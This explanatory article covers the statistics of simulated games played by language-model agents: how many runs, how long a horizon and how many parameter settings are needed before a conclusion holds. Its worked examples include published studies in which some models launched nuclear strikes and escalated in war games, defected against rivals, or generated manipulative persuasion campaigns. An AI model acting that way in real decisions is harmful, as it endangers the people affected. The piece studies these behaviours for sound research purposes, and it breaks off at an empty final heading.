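# Why simulated agent games need longer horizons and more runs before their results support statistical conclusions

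## What a simulated agent game is and where chance enters it

A simulated agent game is a computer program in which several artificial agents play companies, states or citizens in a small simulated world. The agents choose actions, the program works out the consequences, and the cycle repeats. For decades, social scientists have built such worlds, called agent-based models, with agents that follow fixed rules. More recently, researchers have used large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, as the agents. The program describes the situation in words and the model responds with a decision, so nobody has to write the decision rule in advance.

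Researchers can replay a simulated arms race as often as their budget allows, which they cannot do with a real one. They have simulated nuclear crises, markets and whole settlements. Fortune (2026) reported that in one project, Emergence World, a society of Claude agents stayed stable and free of crime while a society of Grok agents died out within four days. Whether such a result is a fact about the models depends on how often the researchers played the game, for how long, and under how many versions of its rules.

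### A race between four AI companies

*AGI Multi-Agent Alignment Simulation* (DavidGhiberdic and Zoe L, 2026), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a game about the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work. Four companies, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and DeepSeek, compete for computing power ("compute"), capital and influence. Each company is played by its own language model, so Claude plays Anthropic and Gemini plays Google DeepMind. Two states, the United States and China, stand above the companies. They have resources and four "values" on scales from 0 to 100, including risk tolerance and openness, but no language model plays them.

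Each turn stands for a year. The program first adds to each country's pool of compute and triggers any event the designers scheduled for that year. Each of the four companies then reasons in writing and proposes up to two actions, without knowing what the others propose. Companies can buy compute, speed up the building of infrastructure, invest capital at a 10% return, build influence, disparage a competitor, lobby their home state, or publish a narrative that shifts someone's values by up to five points. They can also exchange short messages. A jury of three language models (Claude, GPT and Gemini) checks each company's reasoning and proposal against the rules and budgets. A company whose proposal fails can revise it up to twice before forfeiting the turn. The program then carries out all the accepted actions together. If a country has too little compute left to fill every order, the program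 cuts the orders proportionally.

Scoring closes the year. A second jury gives the whole world a "Universal Prosperity Score" from 0 to 100 and gives each company an alignment score, also from 0 to 100, for its conduct in that turn. A third jury adjusts the values of the two states. The program then computes, for each company,

overall score = w_fs × (0.34 × compute + 0.33 × capital + 0.33 × influence) + w_as × alignment score,

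where it first converts compute to a common scale, and where the designers choose the weights w_fs and w_as. The choice matters a good deal. Take a company with 70 points for resources and 40 for alignment, and a rival with 50 and 80. With weights of 0.8 on resources and 0.2 on alignment the first company leads by 64 to 56. Swap the weights and it loses by 46 to 74.

A *run* is one complete play of the game, from the first year to the last. Each year is a *turn*, and the *horizon* is the number of turns in a run, which is three in this game. A *scenario* is a named starting situation and its scheduled events. The post has four: a baseline without shocks; a nationalisation shock, in which the United States partly nationalises compute and China puts its laboratories under state oversight; an escalation of tariffs on AI hardware; and an "alignment breakthrough", a major advance in understanding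 the inner workings of AI models that moves the companies' norms towards cooperation. A *parameter setting* is one full choice of everything the designers fix, such as starting values, score weights, prompts and models. An *outcome measure* is the number the researchers take from each run, such as the prosperity score at the end of year three.

DavidGhiberdic and Zoe L made dozens of three-turn runs. They write that the alignment breakthrough encouraged transparency and the nationalisation shock encouraged companies to consolidate their resources. Runs in which the companies used the message channel had higher prosperity scores. A heavier weight on resources favoured buying compute and investing capital, while a heavier weight on alignment favoured honest messages and restraint in the compute race. Claude had the largest relative improvement of the four players, and no company finished with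 twice the runner-up's score.

They call all this preliminary and list "more runs with statistical analysis" first among their next steps. In a reply to a reader under the post, they added that three turns are too few to support claims about a long-term equilibrium, and that runs of 10 to 50 turns with different parameters and scenarios would help confirm whether the trends hold.

That caution is justified, especially for the finding about messages. The post doesn't report how many runs each scenario had or how much the runs differed. If there were 36 runs, for example, four scenarios would have nine each, and fewer once the designers also varied the weights and model versions. In the same reply, the developers say that players in the current version can always send messages. If that was also true in the runs they compared, the models chose whether to write, and whatever led them to write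 may also have raised the score. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) avoids this problem by making communication a separate experimental condition. War ended 65% of its baseline games and 42.5% of its games with communication. This difference is in the same direction as the one in the AGI race, and the design supports a causal reading much better.

### Where chance enters

*Techniques to Understand Computer Simulations* (Izquierdo, Izquierdo and colleagues, 2009) describes a computer model as essentially an input-output function. This is true even of the chance events in a conventional agent-based model, because the program draws them from a generator that starts from a number, called the seed, and the same seed replays the same run. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) reports 30 independent runs of a simulated online forum with identical parameters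 but a different seed for each, so that the differences between runs come from chance and not from the design. It criticizes earlier work because a single run allows no estimate of uncertainty.

Language models make chance harder to control. A model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, computing a probability for every candidate and then drawing one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely candidates. At temperature 0 the program always takes the most likely token, which should make the text repeatable.

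In practice, a model at temperature 0 often gives different answers to the same request. In an experiment in Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a large open model received the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and produced 80 different texts. All of them were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens and 8 as New York City. The texts differed because servers process many users' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch changes the order in which the hardware adds up numbers. Computers round after each addition, so a different order can slightly change the result, which can change the model's choice between two almost equally likely tokens. With software that keeps the order fixed, all 1,000 texts were identical, but generation was slower. Researchers who rent a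 model from a commercial provider usually cannot install such software. Anthropic's documentation, which *GYROval* (2026) quotes, says that results at temperature 0 "will not be fully deterministic".

How much this matters depends on the model and the setting. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports distinct outputs in about 24% of exact repeats for one small model at temperature 0 and in about 9% for another. At temperature 0.7, nearly every repeat gave a new text. Most differences in wording are harmless, but some change a decision, and this happens with current models too. In *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026), models examined the same simulated financial data three times and reached a yes-or-no conclusion each time. The three stronger models gave the same answer in all three runs for 70 to 85% of the data sets.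 A weaker one, Qwen3-32B, did so for 45% of the data sets without a real pattern and for only 15% of those with a faint one. In a game, unlike in a single question, a changed decision also affects what happens next. If one company buys compute in year one instead of lobbying, all four companies face a different year two.

Fixing the temperature at 0 therefore doesn't solve the problem, and it can also bias the results. Suppose a model would cooperate in 60% of runs at its normal temperature. At temperature 0 it may cooperate in nearly all of them, because cooperation is the more likely choice. The runs would then be very consistent, but the measured cooperation rate would be badly wrong. *GYROval* cites a warning from the statistical literature that lowering the temperature can reduce visible variation by biasing the estimate.

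The judges are a second source of chance. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports 86% self-consistency for a language model judge over repeated trials at temperature 1, and 76% agreement between different judge models. *Rating Roulette* (2025) found that, on a set of chatbot conversations, the most reliable of three judges returned the same verdict in all three runs in only 61.3% of cases. Those were 2025 models, and newer judges may well do better; the developers of the AGI race found that upgrading their juries fixed earlier arithmetic failures. Still, their juries have unusual power over the game. Inconsistent verdicts on a proposal can block an action, and inconsistent verdicts on a state's values change the conditions of the following year. A jury also supplies the prosperity score, so variation among the judges affects both the course of the run and the measurement of its result. A panel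 of three evens out some of this variation, but it cannot remove a bias that all three models share.

Many games also draw events at random, but the AGI race does not. Every run of the tariff scenario brings the same tariffs in the same year. A different AI race, in *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), has two random draws. From the fifth turn on, the race ends after each turn with a probability of 0.2, so it lasts nine turns on average. The leading company then wins a prize of 100 points but may suffer a setback that wipes out everything it earned. The probability of the setback is a maximum risk multiplied by the share of turns in which the company chose the fast, unsafe option. If the maximum risk is 0.60, a winner that chose the unsafe option in half its turns has a 30% chance of ending with nothing. The winner can therefore finish with more than 100 points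 in one run and zero in another, even if every decision is the same.

The last source of chance is the order of play. When agents speak in turn, changing the order changes the history that later speakers respond to, as *When Order Matters* (2026) points out for debates between models. The effect on results can be large, and its direction can differ between models. In *Tracing LLM Reasoning Processes with Strategic Games* (2025), most models won about equally often in either position, but Gemini-2-Flash won 13.2 percentage points more often when it moved first, and ChatGPT-4o won 21.7 points less often. Both AI races avoid this problem by collecting all decisions before any takes effect. But a prompt still has to list the players in some order, and *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) reports that the agent named first tended to defect throughout, while the agent named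 second cooperated more. If the program shuffles the list in every run, this effect becomes part of the chance variation, but if the list never changes, the effect is the same in every run and adding runs will not reveal it.

### Mean, spread and confidence interval

One run is therefore one draw from a range of possible results. Suppose that five runs of the baseline scenario end with prosperity scores of 49, 52, 58, 61 and 70 (the numbers are invented). Their *mean* is 58. The *standard deviation*, s, measures how far single runs typically lie from the mean. Dividing the sum of the squared distances from the mean (270) by the number of runs minus one (4) gives 67.5, and the square root of that is 8.2. The *standard error* measures how far the mean would typically lie from its true value across repeated sets of n runs. It equals s/√n, here 8.2/√5, or 3.7. A 95% *confidence interval* extends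 a multiple of the standard error on either side of the mean. For five runs with roughly bell-shaped scores the multiple is 2.78, so the interval runs from about 48 to 68. Over many studies, 95% of intervals computed this way will contain the true mean.

The standard deviation is a property of the game, so more runs estimate it better but don't reduce it. More runs do reduce the standard error, but slowly, and it would take twenty runs instead of five to halve it. Very small sets of runs also tend to understate the spread. In *Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems* (2025), which applies the same formula to an agent-based model, the estimated relative spread kept rising up to the fourth run and levelled off at the fifth. These are basic statistics, but ordinary question-and-answer tests of language models mostly came without any such interval when *Adding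 Error Bars to Evals* (2024) argued for including one.

### Two meanings of equilibrium

The AGI race examines whether competition and cooperation among the companies could reach a "stable equilibrium". The phrase can mean two things, and evidence for one does not support the other.

In the strategic sense used in game theory, an equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone, usually called a Nash equilibrium. To test for one, a researcher would give one company a different strategy, hold the other three fixed, and see whether that company earns more. Watching the same four players for longer does not test this.

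In the other, statistical sense, a game is in a stationary state when the probabilities of its outcomes no longer change from turn to turn. Izquierdo and colleagues analyse simulations as Markov chains, systems in which the present state alone determines the probabilities of the next one. In a simple chain with two states, two companies that cooperate fall out with a probability of 0.1 per turn, and two companies in conflict make peace with a probability of 0.3. In the long run they will cooperate in 75% of turns, whatever the starting state. After three turns, however, the starting state still affects the result, and the chance of cooperation is 80% if they began as partners and 59% if they began as rivals.

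We can't tell from that 75% whether either company could do better with another policy. Models can keep to a pattern that is not a Nash equilibrium. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) finds that agents in a resource-sharing game and a market game tended to cooperate rather than converge to the Nash equilibrium, although most models could play the best response when the prompt told them to. Conversely, four companies might all follow strategies that none of them would want to change, while conditions around them keep changing. Conditions have to change in the AGI race because the national pools of compute grow every year until they reach a fixed ceiling.

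### Three separate errors

If a study has too few runs, chance differences may look like effects of the scenario. If the runs have too few turns, the study may report the opening of the game as the outcome. If it tries too few parameter settings, it may report a result of one set of weights, prompts and models as a fact about AI companies in general.

The number of runs, their length and the range of weights tested cannot substitute for one another. A thousand three-turn runs of the AGI race would give a precise estimate of the average prosperity score in year three but leave the score in year thirty unknown. A single run of fifty turns would reach year thirty but follow only one of very many possible paths. A hundred runs of fifty turns, all with equal weights on resources and alignment, would not show what the companies do when resources count for more, a change that already altered their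 play in three turns.

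## Why runs count as evidence and turns do not

Nine runs of the AGI race would produce 108 alignment scores, since each of the four companies receives one in each of the three years, but these would not be 108 independent pieces of evidence about the scenario. If one company buys most of the American compute in year one, every later score in that run is produced under a compute shortage, and the scores tend to rise or fall together.

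Agents in the same run depend on each other too. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, 2026), pairs of language models played the prisoner's dilemma for 50 turns, each choosing whether to cooperate or defect. Llama-3-70B cooperated in every turn against a copy of itself. Against the smaller Llama-3-8B, which almost always defects, it also defected in nearly every turn. Counting both players' moves as separate evidence would count much of the same information twice.

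A language model has no memory between calls. It receives a prompt with the history so far and, for any given history, draws its answer independently of its other answers. A researcher who wants to know how a model responds to one particular history can therefore send the model that history 400 times and count 400 observations. In a run, however, earlier answers produce the history. Forty turns of one run show the model's responses to forty histories that all began with the same opening, while the average result of a scenario depends on which openings occur and how often.

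### What 400 turns are worth

The *design effect* is the factor by which this dependence increases the variance of an average (the variance is the square of the standard deviation):

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of observations per run and ρ (rho) is the correlation between two observations from the same run. If ρ is 0, turns from the same run are no more alike than turns from different runs, and if ρ is 1, every turn of a run repeats the first.

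The formula comes from the variance of a sum of m observations, which consists of m variances, each σ², and m(m − 1) covariances, each ρσ². Dividing the total by m² gives the variance of the run's average, (σ²/m) × (1 + (m − 1)ρ). If the observations were independent, the variance would be σ²/m.

For 10 runs of 40 turns with ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 39 × 0.3 = 12.7. The 400 observations therefore carry as much information about the average as about 31 independent ones (400 / 12.7).

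Suppose the agents cooperated in 60% of these turns. The formula for independent observations gives a standard error of 2.4 percentage points and a 95% confidence interval from 55% to 65%. The correct standard error is √12.7 times as large, or 8.7 points. Because there are only ten runs, the multiplier is 2.26 instead of the usual 1.96, and the interval extends from 40% to 80%.

Comparisons between scenarios suffer even more. Imagine two scenarios with exactly the same true cooperation rate, ten runs of each, and a test that should raise a false alarm in 5% of studies. If the test treats turns as independent, it raises false alarms far more often, and longer runs make the problem worse (all rows assume ρ = 0.3):

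| Turns per run | Observations per scenario | Design effect | Equivalent independent observations | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30 | 1.6 | 19 | 12% |
| 10 | 100 | 3.7 | 27 | 31% |
| 40 | 400 | 12.7 | 31 | 58% |
| 400 | 4,000 | 120.7 | 33 | 86% |

At this value of ρ, ten runs can never be worth more than 10/0.3, or 33, independent observations, however long they last.

In a real game ρ is rarely the same for every pair of turns. Neighbouring turns usually resemble each other more than distant ones, so the formula should use the average correlation over all pairs. In the earlier example, two companies fall out with a probability of 0.1 per turn and make peace with a probability of 0.3. Once this chain is in its stationary state, the correlation between two turns is multiplied by 0.6 for each turn that separates them. Over 40 turns the average correlation is only 0.07, the design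 effect is 3.8, and 400 turns are equivalent to about 105 independent ones. Turns provide more evidence here because every run keeps moving between peace and conflict. They provide the least evidence in a game that settles early into one or the other and stays there. A single run can't show which kind of game it is, because a long peace looks the same in both.

### Three remedies

The simplest remedy is to reduce each run to one number, such as its share of cooperative turns, and to do all further statistics on those numbers. Ten runs then give ten observations, and the formula s/√n applies directly. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) took this approach in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, using a game in which six players pay into a shared pool for ten turns and may lose their savings if the pool misses a target. Because players in the same game share a history and a lottery, the researchers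 averaged over all the seats a model held in each game. They then used the bootstrap to build an interval, repeatedly resampling whole games with replacement and taking the middle 95% of the resulting averages. Their 187,000 model decisions come from 3,950 games, with only ten games in each condition.

Clustered standard errors keep the individual turns in the analysis. For each run, the researcher adds up the deviations of its turns from the overall mean and squares the sum, so deviations in the same direction reinforce each other. Adding these squares over all runs and dividing by the squared number of observations gives the square of the standard error. In ordinary tests of language models, where a cluster is a set of repeated answers to one question, clustering can more than triple the standard error, according to *evalci* (2026), which credits *Adding Error Bars to Evals* for the result.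 With ten runs of equal length, this basic version is about 5% smaller than the standard error from one number per run, so it is slightly too small when runs are few. Clustering is useful for questions about turns, such as whether a company lobbies more after a rival has disparaged it, because a single number per run would erase that information.

A multilevel model describes each observation as the sum of an overall mean, a deviation shared by all turns in the run, and a deviation specific to that turn. It estimates the variance of both deviations, and ρ is the variance of the shared deviation divided by the sum of the two variances. The model can include another level for the agents, and it works well when runs differ in length, for example because some games end early in extinction. But the basic version assumes that every pair of turns in a run is equally correlated, and ten runs give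 only a rough estimate of the variance of the shared deviation.

All three remedies assume that the runs are independent, but that assumption can fail unexpectedly. In Huynh and colleagues' game, the program tied the lottery draw to the repetition number, so games with the same repetition number had the same draw in every condition. All ten draws happened to be low, which made catastrophe more likely. Of the 143 games in the main series that missed the target, 96 ended in catastrophe, against an expected 69. Adding more conditions would have repeated the same ten draws. Huynh and colleagues avoided the problem by scoring each game on its expected payoff, averaged over all possible draws.

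### When every run gives the same result

Sometimes the runs hardly differ at all. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos repeated each of their games 15 times with Llama-3-8B and 10 times with three larger open models, at temperature 0.7. They treat the run as the unit of variation because turns depend on each other and behaviour drifts during a game. Their outcome measure is the distance between the players' frequencies of moves and the nearest Nash equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma it is 0 if both always defect and 2 if both always cooperate. These are the means and standard deviations over runs when each model played a copy of itself:

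| Model | Answers at once | Reasons step by step | Reasons privately first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.04 ± 0.01 | 0.04 ± 0.05 | 0.43 ± 0.10 |
| Llama-3-70B | 2.00 ± 0.00 | 0.00 ± 0.01 | 0.93 ± 0.55 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 2.00 ± 0.00 | 0.44 ± 0.75 | 0.84 ± 0.94 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 2.00 ± 0.00 | 0.29 ± 0.29 | 1.34 ± 0.54 |

The three larger models, when they answered immediately, cooperated in every turn of every run. Because the program drew each move at random, this strongly supports the claim that, with this prompt, Qwen2.5-72B cooperates with a copy of itself practically all the time for 50 turns. Ten runs can't rule out exceptions, however. If each run had a 10% chance of going differently, all ten would still agree 35% of the time. The usual formulas don't capture this uncertainty, because ten identical numbers have a standard deviation of zero and yield an interval of zero width.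 Huynh and colleagues warn against reading such an interval as evidence that a model is deterministic.

The result does not generalize to other models or prompts. Llama-3-8B almost always defected under the same prompt. Allowing the models to reason ended the uniform cooperation, and when the two moves were renamed "Circle" and "Square", the three larger models cooperated in only 36 to 52% of turns and their runs differed again. More runs of the same models with the original prompt would not have shown these differences.

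Uniform results also reveal little about anything the outcome measure leaves out. In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. One wins if the choices match, and the other wins if they differ. In equilibrium, both choose at random. In runs at temperature 0, two of the larger models alternated between heads and tails in step with their copies. Their distance from equilibrium was 0.00, yet the same player won all 50 turns.

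The opposite problem appears when runs differ widely. Qwen2.5-32B, reasoning step by step, had a mean distance of 0.44 and a standard deviation of 0.75. Distances can't be negative, so a spread this large suggests that most runs ended near 0 and a few near 2. The standard 95% interval would extend from −0.10 to 0.98, which includes impossible negative values. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against using intervals based on the normal approximation with fewer than a few hundred data points. With ten runs, listing all ten values is more informative than any interval.

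### Fixed seeds and temperature zero

Agreement between runs is evidence of how the game usually goes only if the runs could have differed. Ten runs with the same seed on fully reproducible software are identical, so they count as one observation.

Researchers who try to make runs identical often fail. Setting a fixed seed makes the random draws repeat, but the probabilities the program applies them to can still change because of the same rounding differences that produced 80 texts about Feynman at temperature 0. Huynh and colleagues sent a seed with every call, which the service accepted without guaranteeing the same text. Even at temperature 0, ten games played under the same condition included an average of 5.5 different games.

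Lekeas and Stamatopoulos loaded open models directly instead of using a provider. They state that their runs at temperature 0 repeat exactly, and they report a single run for each setting. Exact repetition is plausible when researchers control the software, but temperature 0 still biases the results, and the bias can be extreme. In one randomly generated dilemma, Qwen2.5-72B cooperated in 98% of turns at temperature 0 and in 1% at temperature 0.7.

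### Thirty runs of a simulated forum

*Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* draws inferences from whole runs of a much larger simulation. Each of its 30 runs simulates 30 days on the technology section of Voat, a defunct forum similar to Reddit. A run starts with 50 agents, and every day some leave and others join. The agents post, comment, search and share links, producing about 1,500 posts and comments per run. The researchers compared these runs with 30 separate 30-day periods from the real forum.

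They took one number per run for each outcome measure and computed a 99% confidence interval as the mean ± 2.756 × s/√30. The multiplier comes from the t-distribution, which accounts for estimating the true spread from only 30 runs. For example, the number of new discussion threads had a mean of 593 and a standard deviation of 32. The standard error is 32/√30, or about 6, and the interval runs from 577 to 610.

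The toxicity scores show how much the choice of unit matters. A classifier scored every post and comment between 0 and 1, and the mean was 0.143. Treating all 45,000 or so items as independent would give a 99% interval from 0.140 to 0.146. The published interval, based on 30 run averages, is more than twice as wide, from 0.135 to 0.151. The published standard deviations imply a design effect of about 5, so the 45,000 items give about as much precision as 9,000 independent ones would. The correlation between items in the same run is below 0.003, too small to notice in the data, but it still widens the interval this much because each run contains about 1,500 items.

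The real forum had a mean toxicity of 0.119, with an interval from 0.108 to 0.129. The two intervals don't overlap, so the simulation was more toxic than the forum. It also produced more comments. For new threads, unique users and daily active users, the intervals overlapped, but this is weak evidence of a match. With 30 runs and 30 real periods, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was at least 0.91 standard deviations. The simulation averaged 37.3 daily active users and the forum 32.7, a difference of 0.66 standard deviations, which a study of this size would miss about half the time. At the more common 5% level, that difference would be significant in a direct test on the published figures. The researchers describe the overlaps as agreement on a coarse scale.

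The real periods are also less certain to be independent than the runs, because they come from one forum with one history. They also varied far more, with a standard deviation of 146 new threads against 32 in the simulation. The simulation's narrow intervals therefore describe the average of one simulator under one parameter setting. More runs would narrow them further but would not make the simulated forum more like the real one.

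## How many runs a conclusion needs

Ten independent runs can be plenty for one conclusion and far too few for another, and a researcher can work out which before starting.

### Comparing two conditions

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the tariff scenario changes the prosperity score in the AGI race. She can go wrong by announcing a difference that is only chance (a false positive) or by missing a real one (a false negative). Most researchers test at the 5% significance level, which means that they accept a false positive in 5% of studies where no difference exists. *Statistical power* is the probability of detecting a difference of a given size if it does exist, and the usual target is 80%. The two targets together determine how many runs, n, each condition needs:

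n = 2(z_α + z_β)²σ² / Δ²

Here σ is the standard deviation between runs, assumed equal in both conditions, and Δ is the smallest difference the study should be able to detect. The z-values come from the standard normal distribution. z_α is 1.96 for a two-sided test at the 5% level, and z_β is 0.84 for 80% power.

The formula follows from the standard error. The mean of n runs has a variance of σ²/n, so the difference between two such means has a variance of 2σ²/n and a standard error of σ√(2/n). An observed difference is statistically significant only if it lies more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. Observed differences scatter around the true difference, Δ, and 80% of them pass this threshold if Δ lies another 0.84 standard errors above it, or 2.80 standard errors from zero. Solving Δ = 2.80 × σ√(2/n) for n gives the formula, which is approximately 16σ²/Δ² because 2 × 2.80² is 15.7.

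The five invented prosperity scores used earlier had a standard deviation of 8.2 points. With that spread, detecting a difference of 10 points with 80% power takes about 11 runs per scenario, 5 points takes 43, and 2.5 points takes 170. Halving the difference to be detected roughly quadruples the number of runs needed. Five runs per scenario would have 80% power only for a difference of about 17 points.

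Researchers usually estimate σ from a pilot study, but five runs are too few for a reliable estimate. If five runs have a standard deviation of 8.2, the 95% confidence interval for the true value goes from about 5 to 24. The study might then need anything from 15 to 350 runs per scenario to detect the same 5 points. A pilot of 20 or 30 runs gives a much more reliable estimate. Researchers should not use the pilot to set Δ, because Δ is the smallest difference that would matter, and a difference observed in a few runs is mostly noise.

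Many outcome measures are simply yes or no: war broke out or it didn't. A yes-or-no outcome with probability p has a variance of p(1 − p), so the formula becomes

n = (z_α + z_β)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

By this formula, distinguishing a war rate of 50% from one of 70% takes 7.85 × (0.25 + 0.21) / 0.04, or about 90 runs per condition. The last column of the table shows how often a study with ten runs per condition would detect the difference using Fisher's exact test, which stays valid with few runs because it calculates the probability of every possible split of the results. The formula is unreliable for the very large difference in the top row, so the number of runs there also comes from the exact test.

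| True rates | Runs per condition for 80% power | Chance of detection with 10 runs per condition |
|---|---|---|
| 10% and 90% | 7 | 96% |
| 50% and 90% | 17 | 30% |
| 50% and 80% | 36 | 13% |
| 50% and 70% | 91 | 5% |
| 50% and 60% | 385 | 2% |

The exact test is cautious with so few runs (its real false positive rate here is about 1%), but even a less cautious test would detect the difference between 50% and 70% in only about 15% of studies. In the experiment on communication between models, war ended 65% of baseline games and 42.5% of games with messages. Detecting a difference of that size reliably takes about 74 games per condition.

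A significant result from a small study can be good evidence that two conditions differ but a very bad estimate of how much. With ten runs per condition, the smallest difference that can reach significance on the exact test is 50 percentage points, such as wars in none of the runs under one condition and in five under the other. If the true rates are 50% and 70%, every significant result will therefore overstate the difference at least two and a half times. *Towards a pragmatic use of statistics in ecology* notes more generally that a significant effect may be inflated or even have the wrong sign. If the true rates are 50% and 60%, about one in thirteen significant results from a study with ten runs per condition would point in the wrong direction.

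### No nuclear strikes in ten runs

Some outcomes worth measuring have rates close to zero. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had language models from 2023 play eight fictional nations for 14 turns, each representing one day. On every turn, each nation chose among 27 actions, ranging from trade agreements to nuclear strikes. The same model played all eight nations in a run. The researchers made ten runs for each combination of five models and three scenarios (a neutral one, an invasion and a cyberattack).

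GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 launched no nuclear strikes in any scenario. The published table gives GPT-4's share of nuclear actions as 0.00% ± 0.00%, but, as with the models that cooperated in every run, a zero-width interval doesn't prove that the model would always behave the same way.

A better method asks which strike rates are still compatible with ten quiet runs. If a run contains a strike with probability p, then n runs in a row contain none with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The one-sided 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

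upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

GPT-4 launched no nuclear strikes in ten neutral runs, which puts the 95% upper confidence limit on its strike rate at 26%. If its true rate were one strike in every four runs, it would still have about a one in eighteen chance of launching none in ten. Pooling the three scenarios gives 30 runs without a strike and lowers the limit on the average rate to 9.5%.

Counting each nation's turns instead of runs doesn't lower the limit on the risk per run. Ten runs contain 1,120 such turns, and if the turns were independent, seeing no strikes would put the limit at 0.27% per turn. But each run contains 112 turns, and a 0.27% risk repeated 112 times comes to 26% per run, the same limit as before.

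For larger n the limit is close to 3/n. Ruling out a strike rate of 1% takes 299 runs without a strike, and ruling out 0.1% takes 2,995. If one strike occurs, ruling out 1% takes 473 runs. Supporting a claim that a model "does not" use nuclear weapons in such a game therefore takes hundreds of runs, even if none of them includes a strike.

The study did find strikes with other models. In the neutral scenario, GPT-3.5 made 12 in ten runs and Llama-2-Chat made four. GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the training that makes a model follow instructions and avoid harm, averaged about 20 per run. Ten runs are enough to distinguish an average of 20 strikes from none, but not to rank GPT-4 below Llama-2-Chat in that scenario. Even if Llama-2-Chat's four strikes fell in four different runs, comparing four runs out of ten with none gives a p-value of 0.087, which is above the 0.05 threshold for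 significance at the 5% level. (The p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there is no real difference.) If all four fell in a single run, there is hardly any evidence of a difference.

Low power also makes it easy to dismiss real effects. Rivera and colleagues report that the average escalation score, a weighted count of hostile and peaceful actions, rose from start to end for every model in every scenario, but that most of these increases were not significant. Each increase alone is weak evidence, but if scores were as likely to fall as to rise, all fifteen combinations of model and scenario would rise together only once in 32,768 studies. Together, the results therefore support a general tendency to escalate over 14 days much more strongly than the separate tests do.

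### When runs end in two different ways

The average number of strikes per run does not show whether many runs had one strike each or one run had many. Any mean has the same problem when a game has two distinct endings.

Suppose half of all runs end in peace with a prosperity score of 80 and half end in war with a score of 20. The mean is 50, a score that no run comes near. A game in which every run ends at exactly 50 has the same mean but carries no risk of war. Now suppose a new scenario raises the mean of the first game to 56. War may have fallen from 50% to 40% of runs, or the score for peace may have risen from 80 to 92. A policymaker would draw different lessons from these two changes, but the mean doesn't distinguish them.

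Reporting the share of runs with each ending, and the average score within each, is better than reporting only an overall mean, and it can take fewer runs. If peaceful runs differ by only about 5 points, four or five of them per condition are enough to detect a rise in their average score from 80 to 92. Detecting the same rise by comparing overall means would take almost 500 runs per condition, because most of the variation in scores comes from the gap between war and peace. Detecting a drop in the war rate from 50% to 40% still takes 385 runs per condition with either method.

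Comparing only the peaceful runs can also mislead. If a tariff causes wars in the runs that would otherwise have been the poorest peaceful ones, the average prosperity of the remaining peaceful runs will be higher even though no run became more prosperous. A paper therefore has to report the share of runs that had a war alongside the averages.

With ten runs, a researcher may not notice that there are two endings, because the rarer one can easily fail to occur. Plotting every run, as Rivera and colleagues did for their escalation scores, at least shows whatever did occur.

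### Five seeds and fifteen comparisons

Most studies test more than one difference. *LLM Constitutional Multi-Agent Governance* (de Curtò and de Zarzà, 2026) simulates a network of 80 simple agents that a language model tries to persuade to cooperate. Every ten turns, the program collects six candidate campaigns, many of them deliberately manipulative, and selects one. In the unconstrained condition, it selects the campaign expected to produce the most cooperation. In the "naive" condition, it removes campaigns that break fixed rules, such as a ban on appeals to fear, and selects the most intense of the rest. In the governed condition, it also considers the risk of manipulation and weakens the effect of the chosen campaign.

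The researchers made five runs per condition and measured cooperation, autonomy, integrity, fairness and an overall score that multiplies the four. With five measures and three pairs of conditions, they had 15 comparisons. If the comparisons were independent and each had a 5% chance of a false positive, a study with no real differences would have a 54% chance of at least one. The Bonferroni correction keeps that chance to at most 5% by dividing the significance level by the number of comparisons, so a difference counts as significant only if its p-value is below 0.05/15, or 0.0033.

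Each comparison used the Mann–Whitney test, which uses only the order of the results. It pairs each run from one condition with each run from the other and counts how often the first condition has the higher value. Five runs per condition give 25 pairs. In all 25, the governed run scored higher than the unconstrained run overall and on autonomy, integrity and fairness.

With five runs per condition, none of these results could have survived the correction. Ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 252 ways. If the condition makes no difference, every split is equally likely, and only two of them separate the groups perfectly (one in each direction). The smallest possible two-sided p-value is therefore 2/252, or 0.0079, which is more than twice the corrected threshold.

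With six runs per condition instead of five, perfect separation would have passed the threshold. Twelve runs can be split into two groups of six in 924 ways, so the p-value would have been 2/924, or 0.0022. Naming the overall score in advance as the only outcome that counts would also have worked. That cuts the comparisons from 15 to three and raises the threshold to 0.017, which five runs per condition can meet.

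de Curtò and de Zarzà explain the failure by the small number of runs and rely on effect sizes instead. They use Cohen's d, the difference between two means divided by the standard deviation. It is 4.9 for the overall score and 10.7 for autonomy, where 0.8 already counts as large. They are right that effects of this size are not chance. A t-test on the overall score, which assumes bell-shaped results but uses their distances as well as their order, would give a p-value below 0.0001.

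The evidence for a difference between the governed and naive conditions is much weaker. The overall scores are 0.737 and 0.726, with a d of 1.0 and an uncorrected p-value of 0.22. If the true d is 1.0, a t-test with five runs per condition would detect it less than 30% of the time, and 80% power would take about 17 runs per condition. The paper nevertheless says that the naive condition confirms that fixed rules alone are insufficient. Its intervals support this for autonomy (0.989 against 0.965), but five runs per condition are too few to settle it for the overall score, the paper's main measure.

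### Power in published simulations

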